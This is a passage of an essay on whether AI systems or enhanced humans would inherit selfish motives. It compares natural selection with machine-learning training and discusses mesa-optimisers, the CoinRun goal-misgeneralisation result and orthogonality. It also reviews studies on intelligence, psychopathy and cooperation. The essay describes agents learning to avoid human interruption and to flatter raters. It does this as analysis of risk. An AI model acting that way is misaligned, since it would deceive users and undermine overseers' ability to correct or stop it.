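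Women and female elephants are also products of natural selection. They are good evidence that selection can produce intelligent animals with little urge to dominate, as the counterargument holds, but not evidence about what happens without selection. To draw a conclusion about that case, Zador and LeCun also need to claim that nothing else could supply the urge, and they don't consider whether an AI might seek power as a means to some other goal. They also write that intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it", which assumes that people know how to set an AI's goals.

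The philosopher Eric Dietrich, in *Homo sapiens 2.0*, goes further and argues that machines could be morally better than people. He blames evolution for much of the worst human behaviour, including child abuse, racism and rape, and a machine would not share that evolutionary past. Moral growth, in his view, means realising that other beings matter just as oneself does. He calls this the Copernican turn, because it removes the self from the centre of the universe. He argues that humans have been making this turn for 200,000 years without finishing it, whereas a moral machine would finish it immediately and recognise that slavery is wrong as soon as it considered the idea. Dietrich concludes that people have a duty to build such machines and then let their own species die out.

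He admits that intelligence alone won't make a machine moral, since there are plenty of intelligent evil people. Builders would also have to give it sympathy, which he thinks is easier than it sounds. But his account of how to do this is circular, because he first makes sympathy an ingredient of the Copernican turn and later tells builders that the turn will produce sympathy. He also considers only the harmful traits that humans inherited from evolution. Evolution, which he blames for cruelty to stepchildren, also produced parental love, and a machine without an evolutionary past would start with neither.

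### What machine learning selects

Eric Drexler gives a more detailed account of why an AI might have no drive to survive. In *The Resource Frame*, substantially revised in January 2026, he writes that people have only met intelligence in animals, so they expect an intelligent machine to defend itself and compete for resources as an animal would. He calls this habit of thought the creature frame. He prefers to regard AI as a resource, a pool of abilities that people can combine and direct.

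His argument depends on what each process selects. Natural selection acts on whole organisms. Every animal alive today comes from a chain of DNA copying that goes back billions of years, and the chain would have broken if any of the animal's ancestors had died before reproducing. An animal's abilities all evolved in bodies that first had to stay alive.

In machine learning, the training procedure keeps parameters, the adjustable values inside the network, that reduce errors on the training tasks. Researchers keep the network designs that learn efficiently, the training methods that reliably produce useful systems, and the data that lead to the behaviour they want. Neither the procedure nor the researchers select for a system's own survival. Each adjustment during training overwrites the previous version of the network. Even a version that does badly is useful, because the procedure uses its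 errors to work out how to adjust the parameters next, whereas an animal that dies young contributes nothing further to its species.

It is often unclear what would count as survival for an AI. One AI product may use dozens of models, starting each for a brief task and then discarding it. A company might also run many copies of a system, combine what they learn and send the same update to all of them, so that the knowledge would persist without any individual copy having to survive.

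Drexler concludes that AI systems have "responsive agency" by default, meaning that they apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or a role. He thinks this can remain true however capable they become. Reinforcement learning needn't change it, because learning to win a game doesn't teach a system to want to play often, or at all.

That seems right for a short game, but long jobs are different. Suppose developers reward an agent only if it completes a week of programming. Training will then reward the agent for saving backups and restarting after faults, and perhaps for avoiding interruptions by people. The objective rewards survival even though the developers never made survival a goal. Drexler's term for such cases is "contingent agency", meaning goal-seeking that results from particular choices about design or training. He argues that people can deal with it by changing those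 choices, whereas an inborn drive would be harder to remove. But these developers can't simply stop rewarding the agent for finishing its work.

### Human motives in the training text

Drexler also describes what he calls the mimicry channel, through which evolution can influence AI indirectly. Language models learn from text by people who feared death, wanted power and made long-term plans. To predict such text well, a model has to learn how those people think, and it can then behave as they would when the context calls for it. This is an objection to the argument that AI can't share human vices because it has no animal ancestors, since the people who wrote its training text did have them.

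In Drexler's view, a motive that a model has picked up from text differs from a drive that organises the whole system, because it appears only in some contexts and developers can modify it. The distinction matters for the remedy, since developers can change the text a model is trained on, while no one can change the evolutionary history behind human drives. It matters less for the danger. If an AI controlling a power station hurt people while imitating a desperate man from a novel, the source of the motive would not reduce the harm. A motive that appears only in certain contexts is also easier to miss in testing.

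A language model that imitates human text picks up good motives as well as bad ones, since much of that text records people comforting the sick, keeping promises and apologising. Mimicry is therefore a reason to expect a model to have the usual human mixture of motives rather than those of a psychopath.

Of the risks from AI, Drexler worries most about systems that please people too well. Social media algorithms hold people's attention, exactly as their owners selected them to do, and he blames them for addiction and polarisation. An AI that gave people whatever they seemed to want might likewise badly harm their judgement and independence without wanting anything for itself.

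He recommends keeping powerful AI under control by dividing large projects as human organisations do. Some systems would draw up alternative plans, people would choose among them with help from other systems, and further systems would carry out tasks with limited authority and resources. He adds that pessimists have to show that every sufficiently capable AI would become dangerously autonomous, whereas he needs to show only one design that would not.

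This is a good reply to a claim about every AI. But a forecast depends on which designs people choose, and a safe design does little to reduce the danger if some companies would rather sell an autonomous agent that needs no committee. Pessimists could give up that claim and still expect somebody to build a dangerous AI.

### Why others find the same argument alarming

If selection for X needn't produce agents who want X, then training an AI to be helpful needn't produce an AI that wants to help. Yudkowsky draws this conclusion from the same facts about sugar and condoms. In a list of reasons for pessimism, quoted in the discussion under *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, he notes that humans don't explicitly pursue the criterion evolution optimised them for, even though it was simple and exact, and he expects the same to happen with AI.

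Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave the problem its technical form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training is a search for a network that scores well on some objective. The network it finds may itself be an optimiser, searching for actions that score well by its own standard. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser. Training is based only on the network's behaviour, so the network's internal standard can differ from the training objective as long as both lead to the same behaviour during training. Making the two agree is the inner alignment problem, which is separate from the outer alignment problem of choosing a training objective that matches what the developers want.

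An AI's values could therefore differ from both its training objective and its developers' wishes. Suppose developers want a medical assistant to give true answers, and they train it with ratings from patients. Patients like confident answers, so the ratings are an imperfect measure of truth. The assistant may then learn to aim at sounding confident, which only partly matches what patients rate highly. If truth has a correlation of 0.9 with the ratings, the ratings have a correlation of 0.9 with sounding confident, and the errors are independent, then sounding confident has a correlation of only 0.81 with truth. That figure holds only for questions like those in training. Similarly, the correlation between sweetness and energy must have been high in the ancestral environment, but it is close to zero for diet drinks.

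Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated a simple version of the failure in 2022. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to jump over obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin after training, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, jumping as skilfully as before. Going right had earned as much reward as going to the coin, so training did not favour either. The mistake became much rarer when the researchers put the coin somewhere else in a small share of the training levels. Developers can therefore correct this kind of error if they anticipate it.

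Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the evolutionary comparison central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). As the economist Robin Hanson summarises their argument in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, knowing how training shaped a mind does little to predict what it will want outside training, just as it would have been hard to predict that humans would like sucralose or that peacocks would like enormous tails. They conclude that developers can't know what today's AI systems will want once they are powerful enough to kill everyone. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares argued that a small discrepancy in what an AI wants could become important once it has more options. A liking for sweet and fatty food served people well until they had the technology to make Oreos and Doritos, and an AI's helpfulness might fail in the same way.

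The examples are less random than this suggests. A biologist who knew that humans had evolved to like sugar and fat could have guessed that they would enjoy a mixture of the two, though nobody could have predicted ice cream in detail. Parental love also spread from biological children to adopted ones, who resemble them in almost every way that a parent notices. In both cases, what people came to value was close to what they had valued before. An AI trained to help people might similarly end up with a distorted form of helpfulness instead of an entirely alien goal. It is uncertain whether that would be good enough, since a slightly wrong idea of helping could do a lot of damage in a system that nobody could correct.

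Hubinger and colleagues are more cautious than Yudkowsky and Soares. They call their work speculative and accept that the problem wouldn't arise if advanced systems seldom became optimisers. They suggest that preventing systems from becoming optimisers, if developers can do it, might be better than trying to give an optimiser the right goal, because a system that isn't an optimiser is less likely to push a flawed objective to a harmful extreme. Drexler proposes something similar, but he is much more confident that people can build such systems.

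Optimists and pessimists draw different conclusions from the same premise. Zador and LeCun infer that an AI need not want to dominate people, and Yudkowsky infers that it need not care about them. Both can be right, in which case the AI would be indifferent to people and its behaviour would depend on whether harming them helped it reach its goals, which the premise alone doesn't settle.

### Is evolution a good model of training?

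*The Evolution Argument Sucks* reconstructs the pessimistic inference in three steps: evolution is like a loss function (the measure of error that training reduces), humans don't want to minimise evolution's loss function, and therefore AI systems won't want to minimise theirs. The essay objects that evolution is not a person and has no goals, but concedes that the inference can be restated without attributing goals to evolution. A more serious objection is that evolution and training work quite differently.

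In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope points out that evolution operates on genes, which set up a brain's learning process and its rewards. Each person then learns from scratch, and most of what they learn is lost when they die. Training a neural network, by contrast, directly adjusts the parameters that hold its knowledge and habits. Prehistoric and modern people are separate groups of learners, so it is misleading to say that evolution trained humans on the savannah and then released them into a world of ice cream. A modern child learns to like ice cream by eating it and finding it rewarding.

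Pope also explains how human behaviour could change so much faster than human genes. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while natural selection changes the genes once. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn passes to the next generation, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. Pope uses these figures to argue against expecting a similarly sudden jump in the abilities of AI, but they also help to explain the gap between human motives and fitness, since people invented condoms and diet drinks far too quickly for their genes to adapt.

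He argues that, to repeat what evolution did, AI developers would have to build a learner whose rewards did not refer to human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than they used to design it, and leave it unsupervised. He compares evolution to a car company run by mad clowns, whose cars sometimes exploded because the clowns used landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers have nothing to learn from those explosions, because they would never use landmines.

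*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard is far too strict. People would lose most of the historical comparisons they use to make forecasts if they had to discard every one where they understood the mechanism and it didn't carry over exactly. That is fair, but a comparison is still much weaker when the two cases differ in the feature that produced the result. Evolution couldn't give early humans a desire for inclusive fitness because their brains had no such concept. A language model has read a great deal about human welfare before its developers start to reward it for being helpful, so it already has a concept that training could turn into a goal, although it has also read about rewards and how to cheat.

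Pope's remedy for AI that develops the equivalent of a taste for ice cream is to avoid rewarding it for doing bad things. Several readers found this too easy. One replied that even if developers never reward any bad action that comes up in training, the system may still discover a new one later, just as people eventually discovered ice cream. CoinRun is a small example, since the agent ran past a coin even though the researchers had never rewarded it for doing so.

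If Pope is right, the human case is weak evidence for pessimists and optimists alike, but it is still true that a process can select for something without producing a desire for it. Learning within a single lifetime, which Pope considers a much better model of AI training, supports the same point. The brain constantly adjusts itself to predict what the eyes will see next. Pope asks whether anyone has ever wanted to sit in a dark room so that their predictions would be perfect. A reader answered that he had come close in a noisy history class, where he wished fewer conversations were going on around him, but most people would rather have a room with a window than a dark one.

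### The traces that remain

The argument shows that a ruthless process doesn't necessarily produce a ruthless agent, but knowing the process can still help us work out what the agent's motives are. Motives that survived selection must have worked reasonably well while selection was going on, which rules out many others. For example, animals that didn't mind being eaten left few descendants, so almost every animal struggles when a predator catches it.

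Such traces are hard to remove. Boudry and Friederich observe that dogs still sometimes bite, and that cattle, sheep and pigs resist slaughter after thousands of years of domestication. Boudry contrasts them with the Ameglian Major Cow in a Douglas Adams novel, which wants to be eaten and recommends its best cuts to the diners. No breeder has come close to producing such an animal. He suggests that AI developers should perhaps aim for something similar, a system that does not resist being switched off, and they have the advantage of not starting with a wild animal.

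An AI that earned high ratings during training by flattering people will probably keep flattering them, whether or not it cares about ratings. Knowing which behaviour earned rewards is therefore more useful for predicting what a system will do than knowing whether the companies that built it were ruthless competitors. The argument also can't show that an AI will be kind, because an AI with no evolutionary past would still have to acquire kindness from its rewards or training text.

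### Enhanced people already have human motives

The reassuring version of the argument hardly applies to enhanced people. Zador and LeCun trust machines because machines never had to struggle for survival, but every enhanced person would descend from people who did. Someone who gets a better memory keeps the fears, loyalties and jealousies they had before. Dietrich thinks these limit how moral humans can become, because preferences for one's own family and group are part of human nature. He doesn't consider enhancement as a way past this limit, although it seems less drastic than extinction.

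The case for alarm is also weaker for enhanced humans than for AI. Psychologists have studied human motives for more than a century, and a modest enhancement would leave most of those motives in place, whereas nobody knows what motives a new kind of AI will have.

Old motives can still have new results. Contraception changed the consequences of the desire for sex without changing the desire itself, and enhancement could do the same to the desire for status. A man who would once have boasted to a few dozen neighbours might, with a far better mind, seek the same admiration by leading a company or an army.

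The argument also applies to embryo selection. Parents who selected for future income wouldn't necessarily get children who cared about money. They might get children who were diligent, or children who were good at taking credit for other people's work.

Uploads could eventually lose the protection that familiar motives provide. A faithful copy would want what the original person wanted, but the owner of the computer might then adjust it bit by bit, keeping each change that made it more productive. That would be something like AI training applied to a human mind. After enough adjustments, the owner would know that the upload worked hard, but not whether it still had the ordinary human affections it started with.

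## The case that greater intelligence brings greater concern for others

Pearce rejects the assumption behind most of the arguments so far, that a mind could become far cleverer without becoming any kinder. He thinks a truly intelligent being would understand other people's pain as vividly as its own. The pain of touching a hot stove is reason enough to pull your hand away, without any moral principle, and Pearce believes such a being would have the same reason to prevent someone else's burn.

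On this view, selfishness is a kind of ignorance. Everyone's experience makes it seem as if the world revolves around them. Pearce calls this an "egocentric delusion" that natural selection favoured because it helped our ancestors spread their genes. Greater intelligence could correct this delusion as it corrects other mistakes. Dietrich's "Copernican turn" is a similar idea, but Pearce says more about how the correction might happen.

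### What Pearce means by intelligence

Pearce complains that IQ tests are "mind-blind". They measure skill with patterns, words and numbers, but not the ability to work out what other people think and feel, which he credits with much of humanity's success. What he calls full-spectrum superintelligence would have both abilities to an extreme degree. It would also understand every kind of conscious experience, so a machine that could prove any theorem but didn't know what toothache feels like wouldn't qualify. These experiences would include some that no human has had, such as those of a bat-like mind that perceives mainly by echolocation.

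Pearce's main evidence that people could feel each other's experiences more directly is a rare condition called mirror-touch synaesthesia. People with it may feel a stab of pain when they see someone get cut, and pleasure when they see someone else's pleasure. He thinks that engineering a stronger version into everyone would make deliberate cruelty practically impossible.

Pearce is less keen on drugs. MDMA (ecstasy) makes people feel affectionate for a few hours, but it may damage the brain. Raising levels of oxytocin, a hormone involved in trust, could leave people open to exploitation by anyone who hadn't taken it. Oxytocin can also make people more hostile to outsiders by strengthening loyalty to their own group. *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?* suggests that parents could instead choose embryos with a variant of the oxytocin receptor gene associated with high empathy. Selecting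 for one variant would achieve very little if empathy, like other personality traits, depends on thousands of them. Pearce also expects the biological remedies to take so long that wars could kill enormous numbers of people first.

### Knowing what others feel and caring about it

Torturers and swindlers are an obvious problem for this argument. An effective torturer has to know what frightens or hurts people, and a swindler has to know what a lonely widow hopes for. Both understand their victims well but harm them anyway.

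Pearce accepts the examples. He says that selective empathy makes people better interrogators and torturers, and that imperfect empathy is dangerous. But he denies that such people fully understand what they are doing. A colour-blind person can learn that ripe tomatoes are red without knowing what red looks like. Pearce thinks a sociopath similarly knows that the victim is in pain but has a poor grasp of what the pain is like. He thinks ordinary people have a milder form of the same defect, and that posthumans might regard us all as "quasi-sociopaths".

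This answer is plausible, because people do seem to care more about suffering they can imagine vividly. But if partial empathy helps torturers, people who gradually enhanced their understanding of others might become better manipulators long before they became kind. For example, a treatment that helped people read faces would help swindlers as much as nurses.

Even complete empathy might not be enough to make a being help others. People often accept their own pain to reach a goal, as marathon runners do, so a being that felt your pain as its own might accept that too if it wanted something badly enough. It might also avoid you. Pearce quotes a mirror-touch synaesthete called Alice who can't bear to look at violent films, but looking away from suffering does nothing to relieve it. People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition that usually follows brain damage, say that they feel pain but don't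 mind it. Pearce could reply that they no longer feel what makes pain unpleasant. That may be right, but it makes the argument close to true by definition, because nobody would count as understanding pain unless it moved them.

Even a benevolent superintelligence might not be good for humans as they are now. Pearce doubts that it would want "omnivorous killer apes" to continue in their present form, and he suggests it might turn a person's matter and energy into a "blissful smart angel". He compares this to educating babies into adults, which replaces the babies without killing anyone. He also thinks idealists are more likely than misanthropes to wipe out humanity, since someone who cared only about ending suffering might decide to end life. Many people would want protection from such beings, even though they would be neither selfish nor psychopathic.

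### Moral truth and the expanding circle

Other optimists put their trust in reasoning. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, just as 7 would still be prime if everybody denied it. Suppose it is a fact that pointless agony is bad. A superintelligence would be better than humans at discovering facts, so it would presumably discover this one. If recognising that something is bad gives every rational agent a motive to avoid it, the superintelligence would avoid causing pointless agony, whatever goals it started with.

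Besides moral realism, this argument requires that greater intelligence lead to moral knowledge and that this knowledge motivate action. Philosophers have no agreed way to check a moral claim as mathematicians check a proof, and some very intelligent people have been badly wrong about morality, including Aristotle, who defended slavery. A realist can answer that Aristotle also got physics wrong, and that both subjects have improved since. The step from knowledge to motive is harder to defend. Many people sincerely believe that eating meat is wrong and eat it anyway. Their belief may give them a motive that is weaker than their appetite, but a superintelligence could also have desires stronger than its moral motives.

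The philosopher Peter Singer gave a historical version of the argument in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). People who live in groups have to justify their conduct to one another, and "because it benefits me" doesn't persuade others, so they learn to give reasons that don't depend on who benefits. They may then notice that the same reasons apply to the neighbouring tribe, then to all humans, and eventually to animals. Singer compared reasoning to stepping onto an escalator without being able to see where it ends.

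Natural selection ought to work against people who make sacrifices for distant strangers. Elinder and Erixson (2023), in *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, summarise Singer's suggestion that such concern may be a side effect of intelligence. If reasoning well gave people 10% more surviving children and the resulting generosity left them with 3% fewer, both traits would spread. But people who reasoned equally well without the generosity would do better still, so the explanation works only if the two traits are hard to separate. That may be true in humans, but nobody knows whether it is true in machines.

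The historical record is mixed as well. Many countries have abolished slavery and passed laws against cruelty to animals, but people have also built factory farms, which Pearce lists with Auschwitz and the slave trade as products of biased empathy. Singer's process starts with people who need each other's agreement, but a superintelligence with no equals wouldn't have to justify itself to anyone. An AI trained on human writing would at least have come across the arguments.

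### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that intelligence doesn't have to bring good goals with it. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve an aim, whatever the aim is. For example, a chess program searches for moves that lead to positions with a high score. If a programmer reverses the scores, the same search will be just as good at finding the quickest way to lose.

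The thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that most intelligent agents would be ruthless or that all goals are equally likely. When Yudkowsky put a version of it to the economist Bryan Caplan (2016), Caplan found much of the wording too full of jargon to judge but agreed that AI systems are not "automatically nice". A moral realist can accept this too, since an AI might become nice only after a great deal of reflection.

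Bostrom even allows that there may be moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them. His thesis would still hold, because an agent could plan brilliantly without being able to understand those facts. Pearce thinks digital computers lack this ability. He argues that they aren't conscious and never will be in any significant way, so an AI running on one could fill the universe with bliss or misery without any insight into what it was doing. He bases this on a conjecture that the unity of conscious experience depends on quantum effects in the brain. He admits that this is not a mainstream view, and he cites the physicist Max Tegmark's estimate that such effects would vanish within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, supposedly too soon to be of any use.

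If Pearce is right about computers, his optimism applies to enhanced humans but not to AI as engineers now build it. Even if he is wrong, a conscious AI might not feel what others feel. In a comment on Pearce's essay, Gordon Worley points out that humans understand other people partly by using the same machinery they use to understand themselves, and that a superintelligence might do it another way. A defender of Pearce replied that an AI without consciousness could take over the world but would lack full-spectrum intelligence, because it couldn't understand every point of view.

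That reply makes Pearce's argument much less useful for forecasting, because people who worry about superintelligence worry about what it could do, whether or not it deserves the name. The argument would be much more reassuring if no agent could gain power without understanding suffering first-hand. Pearce does suggest that a computer couldn't predict or manipulate people very well without such understanding. But swindlers manipulate people without much sympathy for them, and language models already discuss people's feelings fluently, whether or not they have feelings themselves.

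### Are clever people less likely to be psychopaths?

If intelligence reliably produced concern for others, the most intelligent people should be noticeably less callous and manipulative. Psychologists have studied this mainly through the "dark triad" of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) combined 48 samples totalling 10,313 people to test two opposite ideas. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that clever people are freer to behave badly because they can limit the consequences. The "compensatory" hypothesis is that less intelligent people manipulate others because they can't succeed in more respectable ways. The average correlations between intelligence and the Dark Triad traits ranged from −0.05 to 0.03, which supports neither hypothesis.

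O'Boyle and colleagues left out prisoners and psychiatric patients. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022) included offenders and combined 143 studies. Intelligence had a correlation of −0.075 with psychopathy and close to zero with narcissism and Machiavellianism. The small correlation with psychopathy came mainly from impulsive and criminal behaviour, and the tendency to charm and manipulate people was unrelated to intelligence.

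The last result weakens the case for trying to breed or engineer kindness by raising intelligence. Althaus and Baumann thought the most dangerous people would be callous manipulators with good self-control, and higher intelligence apparently doesn't make that kind of callousness rarer. The evidence is mixed, however. When Michels pooled the raw scores of 966 people from seven studies, most of whom scored high for psychopathy, the correlation was −0.32. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that runs online psychological studies, tested 701 people and found that IQ had a correlation of −0.24 with sadism, −0.20 with narcissism and almost zero with Machiavellianism.

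### Giving when nothing comes back

Researchers measure dark traits mostly through questionnaires or interviews. Economists have also tested whether more intelligent people give more away. In the dictator game, one person receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who can't respond. Elinder and Erixson cite nine laboratory studies of games like this one. The more intelligent players gave less in four studies, gave more in three, and gave about the same as others in two.

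Elinder and Erixson's own study is much larger and covers behaviour outside the laboratory. Almost every Swedish man born between 1951 and 1979 took an intelligence test at 18 or 19, when he enlisted for military service. They linked the scores of 1.2 million people to official records of whether they gave to charity, voted in the 2009 European election or had an environmentally friendly car. They then compared twins with each other, because twins grow up in the same family and share many genes.

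| Behaviour | Increase per standard deviation of intelligence, everyone | Same, comparing twins |
|---|---|---|
| Giving to charity | 41% | 26% |
| Voting | 30% | 11% |
| Having an eco-friendly car | 14% | 13% |

These are relative increases. Turnout in that election was 45.5%, so an 11% increase would be about 5 percentage points. Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025) covers the later, published version and gives almost the same figures for the whole population.

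Family background evidently explains much of the link between intelligence and voting and charity. The rest might still have causes other than intelligence, such as genetic differences, since the 5,890 twin pairs included non-identical twins, who share only about half of the genes that vary between people. Also accounting for income, education and family situation changed the twin results little.

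It is hard to see voting and donating as purely selfish, since one vote almost never decides an election and someone who gave 2,000 kronor to charity was still 1,500 kronor poorer after getting 500 back in tax. But Elinder and Erixson don't claim that kindness was the main motive. Clever people may be better at following politics, or find it easier to replace the money they give away. The study also counts a person as a donor after a single gift of 200 kronor, about $20, which is weak evidence of a willingness to make sacrifices. Clearer Thinking found essentially no correlation between IQ and how much people said they donated (0.01) or volunteered (−0.06).

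### Cooperation when it pays

The clearest evidence about motives comes from experiments in which cooperation is profitable. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, recruited 792 people, mostly students at the University of Warwick. In one set of sessions, they gave the students a test of abstract reasoning and, without telling them why, divided them into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring group. Within each group, pairs of students then played the prisoner's dilemma. Each player chose whether to cooperate or defect, and received:

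| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 48 | 12 |
| You defect | 50 | 25 |

Defecting always earned a player more in a single round. But the same two players had a 75% chance of meeting again after each round, so a player who defected to gain 2 units risked losing 23 in every later round if the partner stopped cooperating.

The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups cooperated about equally often at first. As they gained experience, cooperation rose to between 80% and 90% in the higher-scoring group and stayed at about 40% in the other. The lower-scoring students more often defected right after a round in which both players had cooperated, and so lost the gains from continued cooperation.

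The researchers then cut the chance of another round from 75% to 50%, so matches lasted an average of two rounds instead of four. Apart from one unusual session, the more intelligent students now cooperated about as little as the others. The two groups also gave similar answers when asked whether they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice. In a different game, in which nobody could gain by breaking an agreement, both groups cooperated equally well. These results suggest that intelligence helped the students recognise a long-term benefit and stick to a plan, without making them care more about their partners.

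That still benefits the people they deal with. In sessions that mixed the two groups, the less intelligent players earned about 3 units a round more than they would have in a group of their own, and by the end both kinds of player earned similar amounts. The more intelligent players seem to have taught the others to cooperate, by punishing defection and rewarding cooperation, and evidently weren't exploiting them.

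The players in these sessions didn't know how clever their partners were, but enhanced people would often know when a partner was unenhanced. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023) ran the same game with 100 people in Germany and showed some of them their own test score and their partner's approximate score. Players who learned that their partner had scored lower were about 12.5 percentage points less likely to start by cooperating, and the effect grew with the difference in scores. The lower-scoring partners earned about 2.3 units less in the first round of a match, while the higher scorers had no significant loss.

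In another game, two players had to agree on one of two outcomes, each favouring a different player. Players who knew they were the cleverer of the two more often held out for the outcome they preferred. They stopped when the researchers made the payoffs more unequal, perhaps because they expected more resistance.

Distrust explains this at least as well as contempt does, because a player who expects a partner to make mistakes has less reason to risk cooperating. The result is still discouraging for relations between enhanced and unenhanced people, since even small differences between people in the same room made the cleverer players less cooperative.

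### Beyond the human range

The Swedish test puts everyone with an IQ above 126 in the same top category, so it can't show much about exceptional intelligence, let alone superintelligence. Predicting how a far more intelligent person would behave means assuming that the trend continues.

Suppose raising intelligence reduced psychopathy in line with Michels's correlation of −0.075. People with an IQ of 250, ten standard deviations above average, would then average 0.75 standard deviations below today's mean in psychopathy. About 0.1% of them would score above the level that 1% of people exceed today. That would be an improvement, but a small one for such a large increase in intelligence, and a single psychopath with an IQ of 250 might do more harm than ten ordinary ones. For the manipulative part of psychopathy, which has no correlation with intelligence, the share would stay at 1%.

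The trend might not continue, and it might not predict what happens when intelligence alone is raised. Cars with powerful engines usually have good brakes because manufacturers fit both, but putting a bigger engine into an old car doesn't improve its brakes. Intelligent people may be more generous partly because whatever made them intelligent, such as good health in childhood, also made them generous. An implant that raised only intelligence wouldn't have the same effect. The twin comparison makes this explanation less likely for charity and voting, but doesn't rule it out.

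The people in all these studies also had human emotions and lived among others who could reward or punish them. The same would be true of a modestly enhanced person, so the results give some reason to expect that person to be about as decent as anyone else, and better at keeping agreements that benefit them. The results give hardly any reason to expect the same of an AI, which may have learned what people feel without acquiring the emotions that make most people care about others.

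## Did evolution make people selfish?

Natural selection produced the emotions that make most people care about others, and some biologists have doubted that much of this concern is genuine. If human kindness is mostly a disguise for self-interest, enhancement would just give selfish people more power, and an AI that learned from human writing would have learned the disguise. This view supports premise 1, and it can be tested.

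### The biologists' case

In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), the biologist George Williams attacked the then-common habit of explaining animal behavior by the good of the species. A herd of deer is fast because slow deer were eaten and left fewer fawns, so the herd's speed is a by-product of each deer's escape. A deer that hung back to protect the others would leave fewer descendants than the ones that ran. Williams later described human morality as an accident that evolution had produced "in its boundless stupidity". Michael Ghiselin was blunter, writing in 1974: "Scratch an 'altruist,' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed." Richard Dawkins urged his readers to teach generosity because they could expect little help from biology. That passage contained the phrase "born selfish", which he later withdrew.

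Plenty of behaviour supports the view that evolution made people selfish. People favour their relatives, as Hamilton's rule predicts, and can be dangerous to children who aren't theirs. The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson found that Canadian stepfathers beat small children to death at more than a hundred times the rate of genetic fathers. Part of the difference may come from the kind of men who become stepfathers. The rate among stepfathers was also low, at about 3 in 10,000 a year.

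People also favour their own group, even when the group is trivial. In 1971 Henri Tajfel and colleagues told schoolboys in Bristol that their groups were based on their taste in abstract painting, then had them share out money among the other boys. The boys gave more to their own group. Many even accepted less for their group if this put it further ahead of the other.

Status brings reproductive benefits that natural selection can act on. In 2016, Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi combined studies of 33 non-industrial societies and found that higher-status men had more surviving children or other signs of reproductive success, though the correlation was only 0.19.

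Michael Wilson and colleagues (2014) counted 152 known or suspected killings in 18 chimpanzee communities. Most victims belonged to a neighbouring community, and the attackers typically outnumbered them eight to one. In 2016, José María Gómez and colleagues estimated from how often related species kill their own kind that about 2% of human deaths would be caused by other humans, roughly six times the figure for mammals in general. But bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, and Wilson's team found only one suspected killing in four bonobo communities.

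Most of this is evidence of partiality, which is different from selfishness. A father who neglects a stranger's child for his own still puts somebody else first, and a man who joins a raid risks his life for his companions. Ghiselin made the stronger claim that people who seem generous are really after something for themselves. To test that, researchers have to remove anything a person could gain by pretending to be generous.

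### Generosity towards strangers

In the dictator game, a player decides how much money to give a stranger, who can't respond. Christoph Engel combined more than a hundred such experiments in 2011 and found that people gave away about 28% of the money on average, and that 36% gave nothing (reported in Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019, *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*). A purely self-interested player would always give nothing, so about a third of the players appear to be purely self-interested.

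Most of those players were students in rich countries. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2001), in *In Search of Homo Economicus*, took a related game, the ultimatum game, to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers. One player proposed how to divide a sum worth a day or two's wages. If the other player refused, both got nothing. If everybody cared only about money, the second player would accept any offer, and the first would offer as little as possible.

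No society behaved like that. Average offers ranged from 26% of the money to 58%, compared with about 44% in industrial countries.

| Society | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza, small camps (Tanzania) | 27% | 8 of 29 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Ache (Paraguay) | 51% | 0 of 51 |

A generous offer can be selfish if the player fears a refusal. The Hadza fit this explanation, since their offers were close to the amount that would have earned them the most. They also share meat in daily life, but many hunters look for ways to avoid it and give in only because they fear gossip and ostracism. The Ache are much harder for Ghiselin to explain. They refused no offers, yet 94% of them offered more than 40%. Ache hunters also often give up the credit that a hypocrite would want, by leaving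 their catch at the edge of the camp and saying that they found nothing, so that others can discover the meat and share it out.

Henrich and colleagues ranked the societies by how much people depended on markets and how much they gained by working together. The two rankings explained 68% of the variation in offers between societies, while age, sex and wealth explained none of it. Lamelara whalers, who go to sea in crews of a dozen or more, made the highest offers. A good fit is fairly easy to get with so few societies, and the researchers did the ranking themselves. Even so, differences this large between people with much the same genes suggest that evolution didn't fix a single level of selfishness.

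### Paying to punish

People will also spend money to punish free riders. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, put players in groups of four and gave each player 20 tokens a round. Players could keep their tokens or contribute them to a common project, which paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token contributed. Contributing a token cost the player a net 0.6 tokens and earned the group 1.6. If everyone contributed everything, each player got 32 tokens. If one player contributed nothing and the other three contributed everything, the free rider got 44 and the others got 24 each.

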